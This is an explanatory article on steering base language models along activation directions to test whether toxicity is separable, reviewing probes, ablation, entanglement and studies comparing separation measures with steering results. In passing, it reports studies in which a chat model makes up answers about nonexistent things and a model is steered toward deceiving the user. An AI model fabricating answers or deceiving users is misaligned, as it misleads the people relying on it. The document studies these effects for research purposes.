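# Steering base models to test whether harmful concepts are separable

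## What steering a base model is meant to show

Steering a base model tests how a language model represents a harmful concept such as toxicity. A base model has been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The experimenter looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that represents the concept, pushes against that pattern or removes it while the model writes, and measures how much the harmful output falls and what else gets worse. If the harmful output falls sharply and little else gets worse, researchers take the concept to be separable from the rest of what the model has learned. Some also expect a base model that passes this test to be easier to turn into a safe assistant than one that fails.

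### From base model to assistant

A base model given the opening words "The family who moved in next door are" continues them as some page on the internet might. One run may produce a sentence about a barbecue and another a slur about where the family comes from, because the pretraining text contained plenty of both. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, and by that standard a slur is a good continuation wherever it is likely.

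Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Supervised finetuning (SFT) first trains the model to imitate example answers, such as a friendly remark about new neighbours. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the barbecue sentence is preferred and the slur is rejected, DPO makes the barbecue sentence more likely relative to the slur. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All three methods change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in pretraining and stay fixed while the model runs.

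### Activations, directions and steering

Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this vector is a list of 1,600 numbers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the token enters as a vector and how each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that fetch information from earlier tokens. Once the model reaches "are" in the example, attention heads bring in information from "family" and "next door", which affects the prediction of what follows.

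A vector of 1,600 numbers marks a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed arrow in that space. Most work on steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) relies on a weaker version, in which the structure only has to be approximately linear, and stable enough for an intervention to work. If toxicity has a direction, the activations behind the slur should lie further along it than those behind the barbecue.

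One way to look for a direction is to train a probe, a linear classifier that takes activations as input. The experimenter runs a few thousand comments, some of them labelled toxic by people, through the model, records the activations, and fits the probe on most of them. If the probe then labels the remaining comments correctly, toxicity can be decoded from the activations, but this shows little about the model's behaviour. In LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes at telling true answers from false ones and the accuracy of the model's own answers. Because activations can contain information that doesn't determine the output, testing its effect on the output requires intervening on the activations.

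Steering is that intervention. While the model runs, the experimenter shifts its activations along the direction by a chosen amount, the steering strength. Write $h$ for an activation vector, $r$ for a toxicity direction of length one and $\alpha$ for the strength. Steering away from toxicity replaces $h$ with

$$h - \alpha r.$$

Directional ablation instead deletes whatever component of $h$ lies along $r$, and so replaces $h$ with

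$$h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

Steering at strength 4 lowers an activation's toxicity component from 6 to 2, while ablation lowers it to 0. If the component is already 0, the same steering pushes it to −4, but ablation leaves the activation unchanged. Ablation therefore seems gentler on harmless text. However, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the altered vector may not be meaningful, and one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation.

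Either operation may also affect concepts other than toxicity. A model probably represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. If so, some concepts' directions must overlap, and pushing the activations against one direction also moves them along the directions it overlaps with. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap as a concept's entanglement, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between the concept's direction and any other concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. If the toxicity direction overlaps heavily with a direction for talk of foreign countries, for example, an intervention that removes the slur may also stop the model from writing that the new neighbours come from Morocco.

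### The test, and two conclusions people draw from it

To run the test, the experimenter finds a direction for the harmful concept, steers against it or ablates it, has the model continue a large set of openings like the one about the neighbours, and scores the continuations for toxicity. The experimenter also checks the altered model for loss of capability by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text, how it scores on standard tasks, and whether its free writing still makes sense. A concept counts as separable when steering can reliably reduce it with little loss of capability, though some authors call a concept separable when a probe can distinguish it.

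When steering makes a base model's output less toxic with little loss of its other abilities, people draw two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that the base model represents toxicity separately from its other abilities. The second is a prediction that, because of this separability, post-training will produce an assistant that seldom writes toxic text and retains the base model's abilities.

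Steering can give the wrong answer about whether a concept is separable. A toxicity score also falls when the model starts to ramble or changes the subject, and an experimenter who checks only the score will mistake that for success. A bad result is even harder to interpret, because the concept may be entangled with others or the experimenter may have estimated its direction badly.

The forecast also assumes that post-training acts on something like the structure that steering exploits. One argument for this comes from earlier studies that inspired Li and colleagues' 2025 work. Li and colleagues read those studies as finding that alignment training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text and leaves it in place. If that is right, training has a definite target to bypass in a base model where the mechanism is easy to pick out.

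But steering adds a vector without changing the weights, whereas post-training changes the weights using examples that mostly concern other things. Training might suppress the slur through a mechanism unrelated to $r$, so a base model that steers badly could still train well. Training might also disturb a direction that was clean beforehand. Ostermann and colleagues list the interaction between steering and alignment training among the field's open problems, so the premise needs its own evidence beyond a convincing diagnosis.

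### Why a developer would want the test

Steering a base model is attractive mostly because it avoids the compute needed for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues had a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and spent about 47 days on pretraining and about 9 on post-training. A developer who wanted to compare five candidate base models by post-training each of them would need about nine days for each one. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put the final post-training runs at about 7,100 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter version that answers directly and about 97,000 for the version that reasons at length first. Both figures leave out a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that the two versions share.

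Morrison and colleagues found that the final runs used less than 9% of the compute in every post-training stage, and the rest went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. A developer could reuse much, but not all, of that other work on the next candidate. Ettinger and colleagues report that they had to search for the best training settings for a given base model. For SFT alone, they tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours in total.

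Steering takes far less data and compute. In 2023, Li and colleagues found their truthfulness directions with as few as 40 labelled samples, and the intervention adds almost no compute to running the model. Most of the work is generating and scoring a few thousand continuations, which can be done in hours.

Developers have to decide whether to filter toxic pages out of the pretraining text before the long run starts. Filtering is common, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which it weakened both a model's ability to identify toxicity and its performance on most kinds of question answering. They could pretrain each of their own one-billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 H100s. Because small models train this quickly, a developer can train several on different mixtures of text, steer each one, and choose a mixture for the large run, assuming that what holds at one billion parameters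 also holds at 32 billion.

A quick round of SFT is another alternative to steering, besides full post-training. While choosing data for a late stage of pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues put candidate models through such a round and scored the results to check that gains in the base model survived. They were interested in abilities such as mathematics and coding, but a developer could add a toxicity score. This kind of trial takes more compute than steering but resembles full post-training much more closely. Steering is therefore the better choice only if the saved compute matters or if it can isolate one concept in a way that a round of SFT cannot.

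### From controlling a model to judging it

Researchers were changing models' outputs by editing their internal vectors before today's language models existed. By 2016, image-generation researchers could make a generated face smile by shifting the generator's internal vector in a fixed direction. Many early methods for controlling generated text instead raised or lowered the output probabilities of particular words.

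*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) attached a tiny classifier to GPT-2 without changing the model's weights. Before each new token, the method used the classifier's gradient (the change in activations that would most improve its score) to adjust the model's stored activations several times. With a toxicity classifier, the share of toxic continuations after prompts built to provoke racist text fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell for two groups and rose slightly for a third. Dathathri and colleagues already described the strength of the adjustment as a setting that users must balance against fluency. The method was slow because every token required extra backward passes through the network.

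Two papers in 2023 replaced the repeated gradient steps with a fixed vector that the experimenter computes once. Li and colleagues used probes to find the attention heads in LLaMA-7B whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations towards truth at every token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. The model's loss on ordinary text worsened from 2.16 to 2.48. SFT on the same small set of questions raised the score to only 36.1%, but the loss improved slightly, to 2.10.

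In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They recorded the residual stream for "Love" and for "Hate", subtracted one from the other, and added the difference back while the model generated text. A later revision of the paper covers toxicity. On OPT, a model from Meta, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7. The OPT result, a modest drop in toxicity with a considerable loss of fluency, would be discouraging if it reflected the model, but it could just as well reflect the vector, which came from very little data.

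All of this work, including Turner and colleagues' experiments on OPT, took the model as given and tested how well a technique could control it. In 2025, Li and colleagues instead kept the steering method fixed and varied the base model. They pretrained small models with different amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan and found that, up to a point, models trained on more of it were easier to detoxify. Their experiment treated ease of steering as a property of the base model that the choice of pretraining data could raise or lower.

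*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* calls the property alignability but does not formally define it. Its closest statement to a definition is that a base model with a better concept of toxicity should be easier to influence towards being less toxic. The lay summary on the conference's website makes a broader claim, that some toxic data makes harmful output easier to reduce later.

The word suits the forecast better than the diagnosis, because it suggests that alignment in general will go well. Most of the evidence behind it comes from steering and prompting, which Li and colleagues count as post-training techniques. By that definition, a base model that steers well has already, to some extent, post-trained well. If post-training means training that changes the weights, steering well no longer implies post-training well, and the SFT and DPO results, which the paper treats more briefly, bear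 most directly on the forecast.

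## What separable means, and whether the measures agree

People call a concept separable for three different reasons: a probe can detect it in the activations, its direction overlaps little with other directions, or steering can reduce it with little loss of capability. A developer who wants a safer model cares about the effect of steering, but testing that means generating and scoring thousands of continuations. Probe accuracy and overlap can be measured from recorded activations alone, so they would save a lot of work if they reliably predicted the effect of steering.

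### Decodable, unentangled, steerable

The usual measure of whether a concept is decodable is a probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so a concept whose examples barely fall on the right sides of the line can get the same mark as one whose examples lie far apart. The discriminability index, written $d'$, distinguishes the two cases. Project each activation onto a chosen direction, so that every example becomes a single number, and compute

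$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages of the toxic and the harmless examples and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. Suppose toxic comments average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 2. Then $d'$ is 2, and if both groups are bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the averages sorts about 84% of the comments correctly. With a standard deviation of 1, $d'$ is 4 and the share rises to about 98%. All of these numbers depend on which direction the experimenter projects onto, and that choice explains part of the disagreement between the studies below.

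A concept is unentangled if its entanglement is close to 0. In symbols, for directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length one, the entanglement of concept $i$ is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Subtracting 5 units along the toxicity direction changes an activation's component along another direction by 5 times the cosine between them. If the direction for talk of foreign countries has a cosine of 0.8 with toxicity, the component along it drops by 4 units. At a cosine of 0.2 it drops by 1. At −0.8 it rises by 4, which is equally unwanted, so the formula uses the absolute value. Li and colleagues add that every concept has an antonym pointing the opposite way, so a cosine near −1 with a concept means a cosine near 1 with its antonym.

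The formula counts only the nearest neighbour, so a direction with one neighbour at 0.5 scores worse than a direction with fifty neighbours at 0.4, although steering along the second probably disturbs more. Experimenters also have no complete list of the concepts in a real model, so they take the maximum over the few directions already found and may miss the worst overlap.

Whether a concept is steerable depends on the model's output. Let $H(\alpha)$ be the average harm score of the continuations at steering strength $\alpha$, and $C(\alpha)$ the capability cost at that strength. If the developer will accept a cost of at most $c$, the quantity of interest is

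$$\Delta H(c) = H(0) - \min_{\alpha:\, C(\alpha) \le c} H(\alpha),$$

the largest fall in harm available within that budget. A concept is steerable if the fall is large even when $c$ is small. Most of the studies below use "steerability" more loosely, for how far steering moves the output, and leave out the cost.

These measures need not agree. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a type of failure in medical question answering that a probe could detect but steering did not correct. By the paper's measure, 88% of the signal that marked the failure overlapped with computation the task needed. The signal was therefore decodable but entangled with the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On individual questions, the probe's confidence was unrelated to the effect of steering (a correlation of −0.002). The paper also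 cites Nadaf (2026) on the reverse case, in which steering worked although a probe could not detect the concept.

### Superposition and the Welch bound

According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, a model stores more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The model can still work despite the overlap because most concepts are absent from most texts, so two overlapping directions are seldom in use together.

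The Welch bound gives the least overlap that such crowding allows. For $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $M$, the most entangled concept must satisfy

$$\max_i E_i \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N - 1)\,M}}.$$

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is the square root of $8/(11 \times 4)$, or about 0.43. At least one pair of the 12 directions must have an absolute cosine at least this large, however the network arranges them.

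The bound applies to the whole set, so a single concept can have a much lower entanglement. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5. Spacing the lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If one line is instead at 80 degrees to both of the others, its entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two are then only 20 degrees apart and have an entanglement of 0.94. Training could in principle make toxicity's direction less entangled in the same way, by moving the directions of other concepts closer together, and a developer would want to know which concepts were affected.

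In a large model, however, the bound is tiny. It is at most $1/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.025 for the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL. At that cosine, steering 5 units along toxicity would shift the activation by an eighth of a unit along a neighbouring concept's direction. If toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with another concept in a model of this size, a shortage of dimensions is not enough to explain it. Either training placed the two directions close together, perhaps because the concepts occur together in the text, or the experimenter's estimate of one direction includes part of the other.

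### Whether more data gives a concept a cleaner direction

Li and colleagues suspected that a concept becomes more entangled when the training text contains little of it. To test this, they needed a model whose features they could list completely, so they trained small transformers on strings from three artificial cyclic Markov chains. Each chain runs through four symbols in a fixed order and then starts again. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D, while another repeats A, C, B, D. A string can begin at any of the four symbols, so the three chains yield 12 distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues treated each sequence as one feature. The transformers had four layers and a residual stream of only four dimensions, which forced the features to overlap.

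One chain represented toxicity in a filtered corpus. Li and colleagues varied how many strings it contributed relative to the others, and trained ten models with different random seeds on each mixture. They used probes to find the feature directions, then compared the rare chain's features with the rest. Entanglement for features in this small space was around 0.8. The rare features started out more entangled than the others, but their entanglement dropped sharply toward the average of the rest as their data increased.

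This supports the idea that scarcity makes a concept more entangled. It gives less reason to think that adding data can make a concept cleaner than its neighbours, since the rare features only caught up. The value of 0.8 is also nearly twice the minimum of 0.43, so even the features with plenty of data were far from optimally spread, and something besides the number of dimensions affected how they were arranged. Li and colleagues did not steer the toy models, so the experiment connects the amount of data to the geometry but doesn't show whether better geometry makes a model easier to control.

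Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar dependence on data in full-sized base models, though for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activation for the subject (France) to the activation from which it predicts the object (Paris). They then used the map to edit a subject's activation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. An edit to "Miles Davis", for example, should make the model say he played the guitar. The share of successful edits, which they call causality, measures whether the relation has a linear form that the model uses.

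Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in the pretraining text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at both early and late checkpoints of the OLMo models, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the linear structure. Some knowledge never took a linear form. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time, and each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

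Causality is measured by an intervention, so these results bear more directly on steering than the toy experiment does. But toxicity is very different from a fact. A factual relation links each subject to its own object, and a researcher can count how often the two names appear together, whereas toxicity is one property that can be expressed in countless ways, with nothing comparable to count. If the thresholds did apply to toxicity, they would weaken the case for adding toxic text, because a filtered corpus of many billions of tokens may well still contain several thousand toxic passages. That case depends on toxicity requiring far more examples than a fact does, which is plausible because toxicity is so varied, but Merullo and colleagues' data cannot confirm it.

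### Whether a cheap measurement can replace steering

Several recent studies have looked for a statistic, computed from activations alone, that predicts how well steering works. Most measured many concepts in the same model and checked whether steering works better for the concepts that are better separated.

The best evidence from base models comes from Billa (2026), *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa's predictor uses the output matrix, which normally converts the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token. Applying this matrix to an earlier layer's vector, a technique called the logit lens, shows which token the model would output if it stopped there. The predictor measures how often the correct answer already has the top score. Billa tested it on 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers such as "Europe" and "Asia". Billa then steered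 towards one answer by adding the average activation for prompts with that answer minus the average for the rest (a difference of means). Across the families, the predictor and the largest rise in the chosen answer's probability had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five base models.

Part of that correlation comes from families where the predictor was close to zero and steering did nothing. Among families that scored above 0.1, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Some agreement is also built in, because the predictor and the outcome both depend on the output matrix. This is not a problem when the goal is to change a single word, but no single word identifies text as toxic. The families closest to harm provide little evidence, because steering had little effect on them. On Gemma-2-2B, the family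 with the answers "dangerous" and "safe" scored zero on the predictor, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.001. The increase was 0.019 for "positive" and "negative", compared with 0.198 for the continents.

Billa also partly accounted for side effects by dividing the effect of steering by the disturbance it caused on 50 unrelated prompts. This ratio is closer to what a developer needs, but its correlation with the predictor was weaker, at 0.63 to 0.65 in three models.

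The same paper gives strong evidence that the accuracy of ordinary probes is a poor guide to where steering works. Trained probes classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

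Two studies of chat models, which have already been post-trained, found that separation predicts how well steering works when it is measured along the steering direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. One set asks whether the model would take ten dollars now or a hundred in a week. Braun filled in each question with one answer and then the other, and used the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers as the steering vector. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ along that vector shifted further towards the intended answer. Steering also backfired on a smaller share of their questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

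Braun repeated the measurement along directions from trained classifiers. The two groups of activations hardly overlapped along these directions, even for behaviours that steered badly, although $d'$ was still lower for those behaviours in the examples Braun shows. Braun concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction one uses. That seems too strong, because $d'$ along the difference of means had no significant correlation with $d'$ along one of the classifier directions across the 36 behaviours, so the two are unlikely to predict steering equally well.

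Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six chat models from three families and 38 sets of questions, seven of them about safety. As in Braun's thesis, steerability here means how quickly the gap between the model's scores for the two answers changes with steering strength. Their best predictor of it was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for the layer or for the set of questions. They did not check free text, and they warn that steering might shift better separated behaviours further and still make the text less fluent.

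They also tested what the ratio detects, using artificial activations for which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. It had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the largest overlap between the features, which is close to what Li and colleagues call entanglement. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the experimenter's examples were too few or too noisy to find the direction, and a high ratio is possible even when entanglement is heavy. The ratio therefore can't be used to measure entanglement, and presumably neither can its close relative $d'$.

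### The evidence against

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between how well a behaviour's positive and negative examples separated and how strongly the steered model showed that behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, being extraverted, deceiving the user and impersonating Marie Curie. Another model scored how strongly the resulting free text showed the behaviour, and the correlation between that score and the separation was −0.045.

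Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a single failure in more depth. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model, about nonexistent things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and it usually made up an answer. From the fifth layer on, a probe could tell questions about invented things from questions about real ones with a perfect AUC of 1.000. AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The difference of means between the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

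Galeone and colleagues built another direction from the output matrix, using words that open a refusal, such as "cannot". Its cosine with the difference of means was −0.06, and its cosine with a detecting direction, also built from the output matrix, was only 0.12. The second cosine was almost exactly the same in the base model. Because both directions in that comparison come from the output matrix, the match mainly reflects how little post-training changed the matrix and is not evidence about how the base model responds to steering.

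They had hoped that the cosine between a detecting and a controlling direction would predict steerability, but they report that it does not. Their two detecting directions both worked almost perfectly but were nearly at right angles to each other (a cosine of 0.11), so there was no single detecting direction to compare with the controlling one. The cosine between separately built directions was also close to zero for wrapping JSON output in code marks, a behaviour that steered easily.

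A third negative result comes from comparing two directions for the same concept. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had chat models write a heading before each step of their work, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", where a "Code" heading leads to a tool call. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe distinguished the activations at the two headings with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction left 1.235 tool calls per question on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 0.235 when steering along the difference of means.

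| Study | Model | What counted as separation | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Five base models | How often the output matrix already picks the right word | Change in one word's probability | Rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Braun | One chat model | $d'$ along the steering vector | Shift between two given answers | Significant correlation |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Six chat models | Signal-to-noise ratio of the difference of means | Shift between two given answers | Correlation 0.69 to 0.82 |
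| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B, version unspecified in the methods | Size of the difference between the examples | Judged strength of the behaviour in free text | Correlation −0.045 |
| Galeone and colleagues | One chat model for steering | AUC of a probe | Refusals to answer about invented things | AUC 1.000, but the difference of means backfired |
| Chen and colleagues | One chat model for the probe comparison | AUROC of a probe | Tool calls per question | AUROC 1.000, but the probe steered far worse than the difference of means |

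### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues steered tool use very well, though not along the direction that a probe found, so their result is not a case of a decodable concept that resists steering. A probe's direction can differ greatly from the difference of means because it also depends on noise. Suppose activations have two axes. On the first, the toxic and harmless averages are 10 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 5. On the second, the averages are only 0.1 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.01. The value of $d'$ is 2 on the first axis and 10 on the second. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the classifiers Braun used, weights each axis here by the gap divided by the variance, which gives weights of 0.4 and 1,000. Its direction therefore lies almost entirely along the second axis, while the difference of means lies almost entirely along the first.

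The second axis is better for labelling examples, but the better axis for steering depends on how later layers use each one. If they respond only to the first, pushing along the probe's direction changes nothing. A hard enough push could even be harmful, because 5 units on the second axis is 500 standard deviations, far outside anything the model produces on real text.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this explanation by restricting probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. The restricted probes detected concepts slightly less accurately, with a median of 90.4% compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. But they steered much better, often about as well as a difference of means. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on directions with little effect on the rest of the model. This also fits Billa's finding that probes do well at early layers where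 steering fails, since Billa's predictor measures whether the concept is in a form the output matrix can use.

The same explanation cannot fully account for Galeone and colleagues' result, because the difference of means also failed there. The choice of examples to compare probably matters. Braun contrasted activations for an answer that shows the behaviour with activations for one that doesn't, and Chen and colleagues contrasted headings that lead to a tool call with those that don't. Galeone and colleagues contrasted questions about invented things with questions about real ones, so their direction represented something about the input rather than the model's response to it. The same problem could arise with toxicity, because a probe trained on comments that people wrote learns to recognise toxic text, whereas steering has to change the text that the model writes.

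Bas and Novak's null result is the hardest to interpret because their study differs from the positive ones in several ways. They describe their measure both as a difference in activations and as a difference in how strongly the examples express the behaviour. Unlike $d'$, neither version divides by the spread within each group. Their outcome was the average score of the steered text, whereas the other studies measured how much steering changed the output, so a behaviour that the model already showed without steering would score well on theirs. They also included public figures, where steering would have to supply biographical facts. Steering scored 51.4 on these, against 89.1 for telling the model whom to imitate. Finally, the steered text had an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 under prompting.

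Any of these differences could have hidden a real relation. The relation may also hold only when the outcome is a choice between two given answers, and not in free text. If so, it would be little help in screening for toxicity, which is a property of free text. Calculating $d'$ for the same 50 behaviours and comparing it with the change in score at a fixed level of coherence would do much to settle the question.

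For now, $d'$ or the signal-to-noise ratio is a sensible check to run before steering. If the value along the intended steering vector is low, the vector is probably poor, and better examples may help. A high value is a reason to run the full test but does not replace it, since none of these studies used it to predict a fall in harmful free text at a fixed loss of capability in a base model. Plain probe accuracy is less useful, because it can be close to perfect whether or not steering works.

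A developer choosing between base models needs to compare one concept across several models, but these correlations compare different concepts, sets of questions or layers, mostly within one model. What makes some concepts easier to steer than others seems to be largely the same across models. Braun cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, which found that the steerability of behaviours was strongly correlated between two chat models and attributed steerability more to the set of questions than to the model. Billa likewise found that the predictor computed on Gemma-2-2B correlated at 0.88 with the effect of steering in Llama-3.1-8B, about as strongly as the predictor computed on Llama itself.

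Billa's data on five Pythia base models of different sizes allow a rough check of whether a developer could use the predictor to choose between models. Both the average predictor and the average effect of steering were higher in the largest model than in the smallest. But between the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the predictor rose from 0.075 to 0.087 while the effect fell from 0.038 to 0.022. A developer using the predictor to choose between those two would have picked the one that steered worse. Because the five models differed in size but shared their training data, these results don't show whether such a statistic could rank models of the same size trained on different text.

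## Finding a direction in a base model and intervening on it

Developers cannot yet use an easily computed statistic to predict which of several base models will steer best, so they have to steer each one. This involves collecting contrasting text, estimating a direction from it, choosing where in the network to intervene, and changing the activations there while the model generates text. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a separable concept look entangled. Much of the evidence on good choices comes from work on truthfulness or on chat models, so it is only a starting point for testing base models for toxicity.

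### Contrast data

Contrast data consist of toxic passages and harmless passages that should otherwise be alike. If most toxic passages are about immigration and most harmless ones are about cooking, the estimated direction will partly represent immigration, and steering against it will change the topic of the output. Unequal lengths may cause a similar problem, since activations can reflect a token's position in the text. Matching the two sets for topic and length removes both differences.

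The passages should be text for the model to continue, because a base model does not follow instructions. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, gave a base model the line "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!", and it continued with news of a band's latest album. After light instruction tuning, the model replied to the insult but thanked the user for the compliment. Asking a base model to write something rude about the neighbours would probably fail too, so it is better to use a passage in which someone is already being rude about them.

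Testing some concepts requires a task, such as answering questions truthfully. If the experimenter puts a few worked examples before each question, the base model will usually continue in the same format. These examples can change the result a great deal. Li and colleagues (2023) found that inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B raised the combined score for truth and informativeness by 13 points without examples in the prompt, but by only 1.9 points, from 49.5% to 51.4%, with them. Results from two base models are therefore comparable only if both models get the same prompt. Tests of toxicity mostly avoid this problem, since a base model can continue an opening without examples.

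*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detoxifying base models that takes half of its contrast data from the model itself. The team had GPT-2-large write 10,000 passages without a prompt, scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, and kept the 500 most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each of these to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. The team kept only pairs whose two versions had similar likelihoods, because other pairs might differ in fluency as well as toxicity. Finally, they put a short cue before each passage that marked it as toxic or non-toxic.

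They also used 100 prompts to test which parts of this method matter. They measured toxicity by taking the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaging across prompts. The result was 0.203 with the full method, 0.216 when the toxic and harmless passages were not in matched pairs, and 0.327 with ready-made pairs from an existing dataset. Using text in the model's own style seems to matter more than exact pairing. But the ready-made pairs also reduced fluency less, so part of the gap may be due to weaker steering.

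In DeStein's pairs, GPT-2 wrote every toxic passage and GPT-4 wrote every harmless one, on instructions to be respectful and positive. The resulting direction may therefore partly reflect cheerfulness and other differences between the two models' writing. An experimenter could avoid this by sampling many continuations of the same opening from the base model and pairing a toxic one with a harmless one of similar length. Using text the model generated may also avoid the problem that Galeone and colleagues had when they contrasted text their model was given as input.

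The experimenter needs separate text for estimating the direction, for choosing the layer and strength, and for measuring the result. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, split their datasets 3:1:1 for these purposes. With 32 layers and 10 strengths, there are 320 settings. The setting that scores best on one set of prompts does so partly by luck, and the experimenter can find out how much only by testing it on new prompts.

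### Estimating the direction

The simplest estimate is the difference of means between toxic and harmless activations, scaled to length one:

$$d = m_{\text{toxic}} - m_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

The main alternative is to train a probe and use its weights, scaled to length one, as $r$. Li and colleagues compared probe weights with the difference of means on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each. The unsteered model scored 30.5% on truth and informativeness, a random direction gave 31.2%, probe weights gave 34.8% and the difference of means gave 42.3%. The difference of means also raised the model's loss on ordinary text more, from 2.16 to 2.41, compared with 2.21 for the probe. It may have scored higher because it is a better direction, or only because it still works at a higher steering strength.

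EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a proof that supports using the difference of means, $d$. Suppose later layers read toxicity by taking the dot product of the activation with some vector $\beta$, which the experimenter doesn't know. The proof assumes only that this readout predicts the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess would. The readout must then be higher on average for toxic passages than for harmless ones, so $\beta \cdot d$ must be positive. Subtracting a positive multiple of $d$ from the activation therefore lowers the readout for any such $\beta$.

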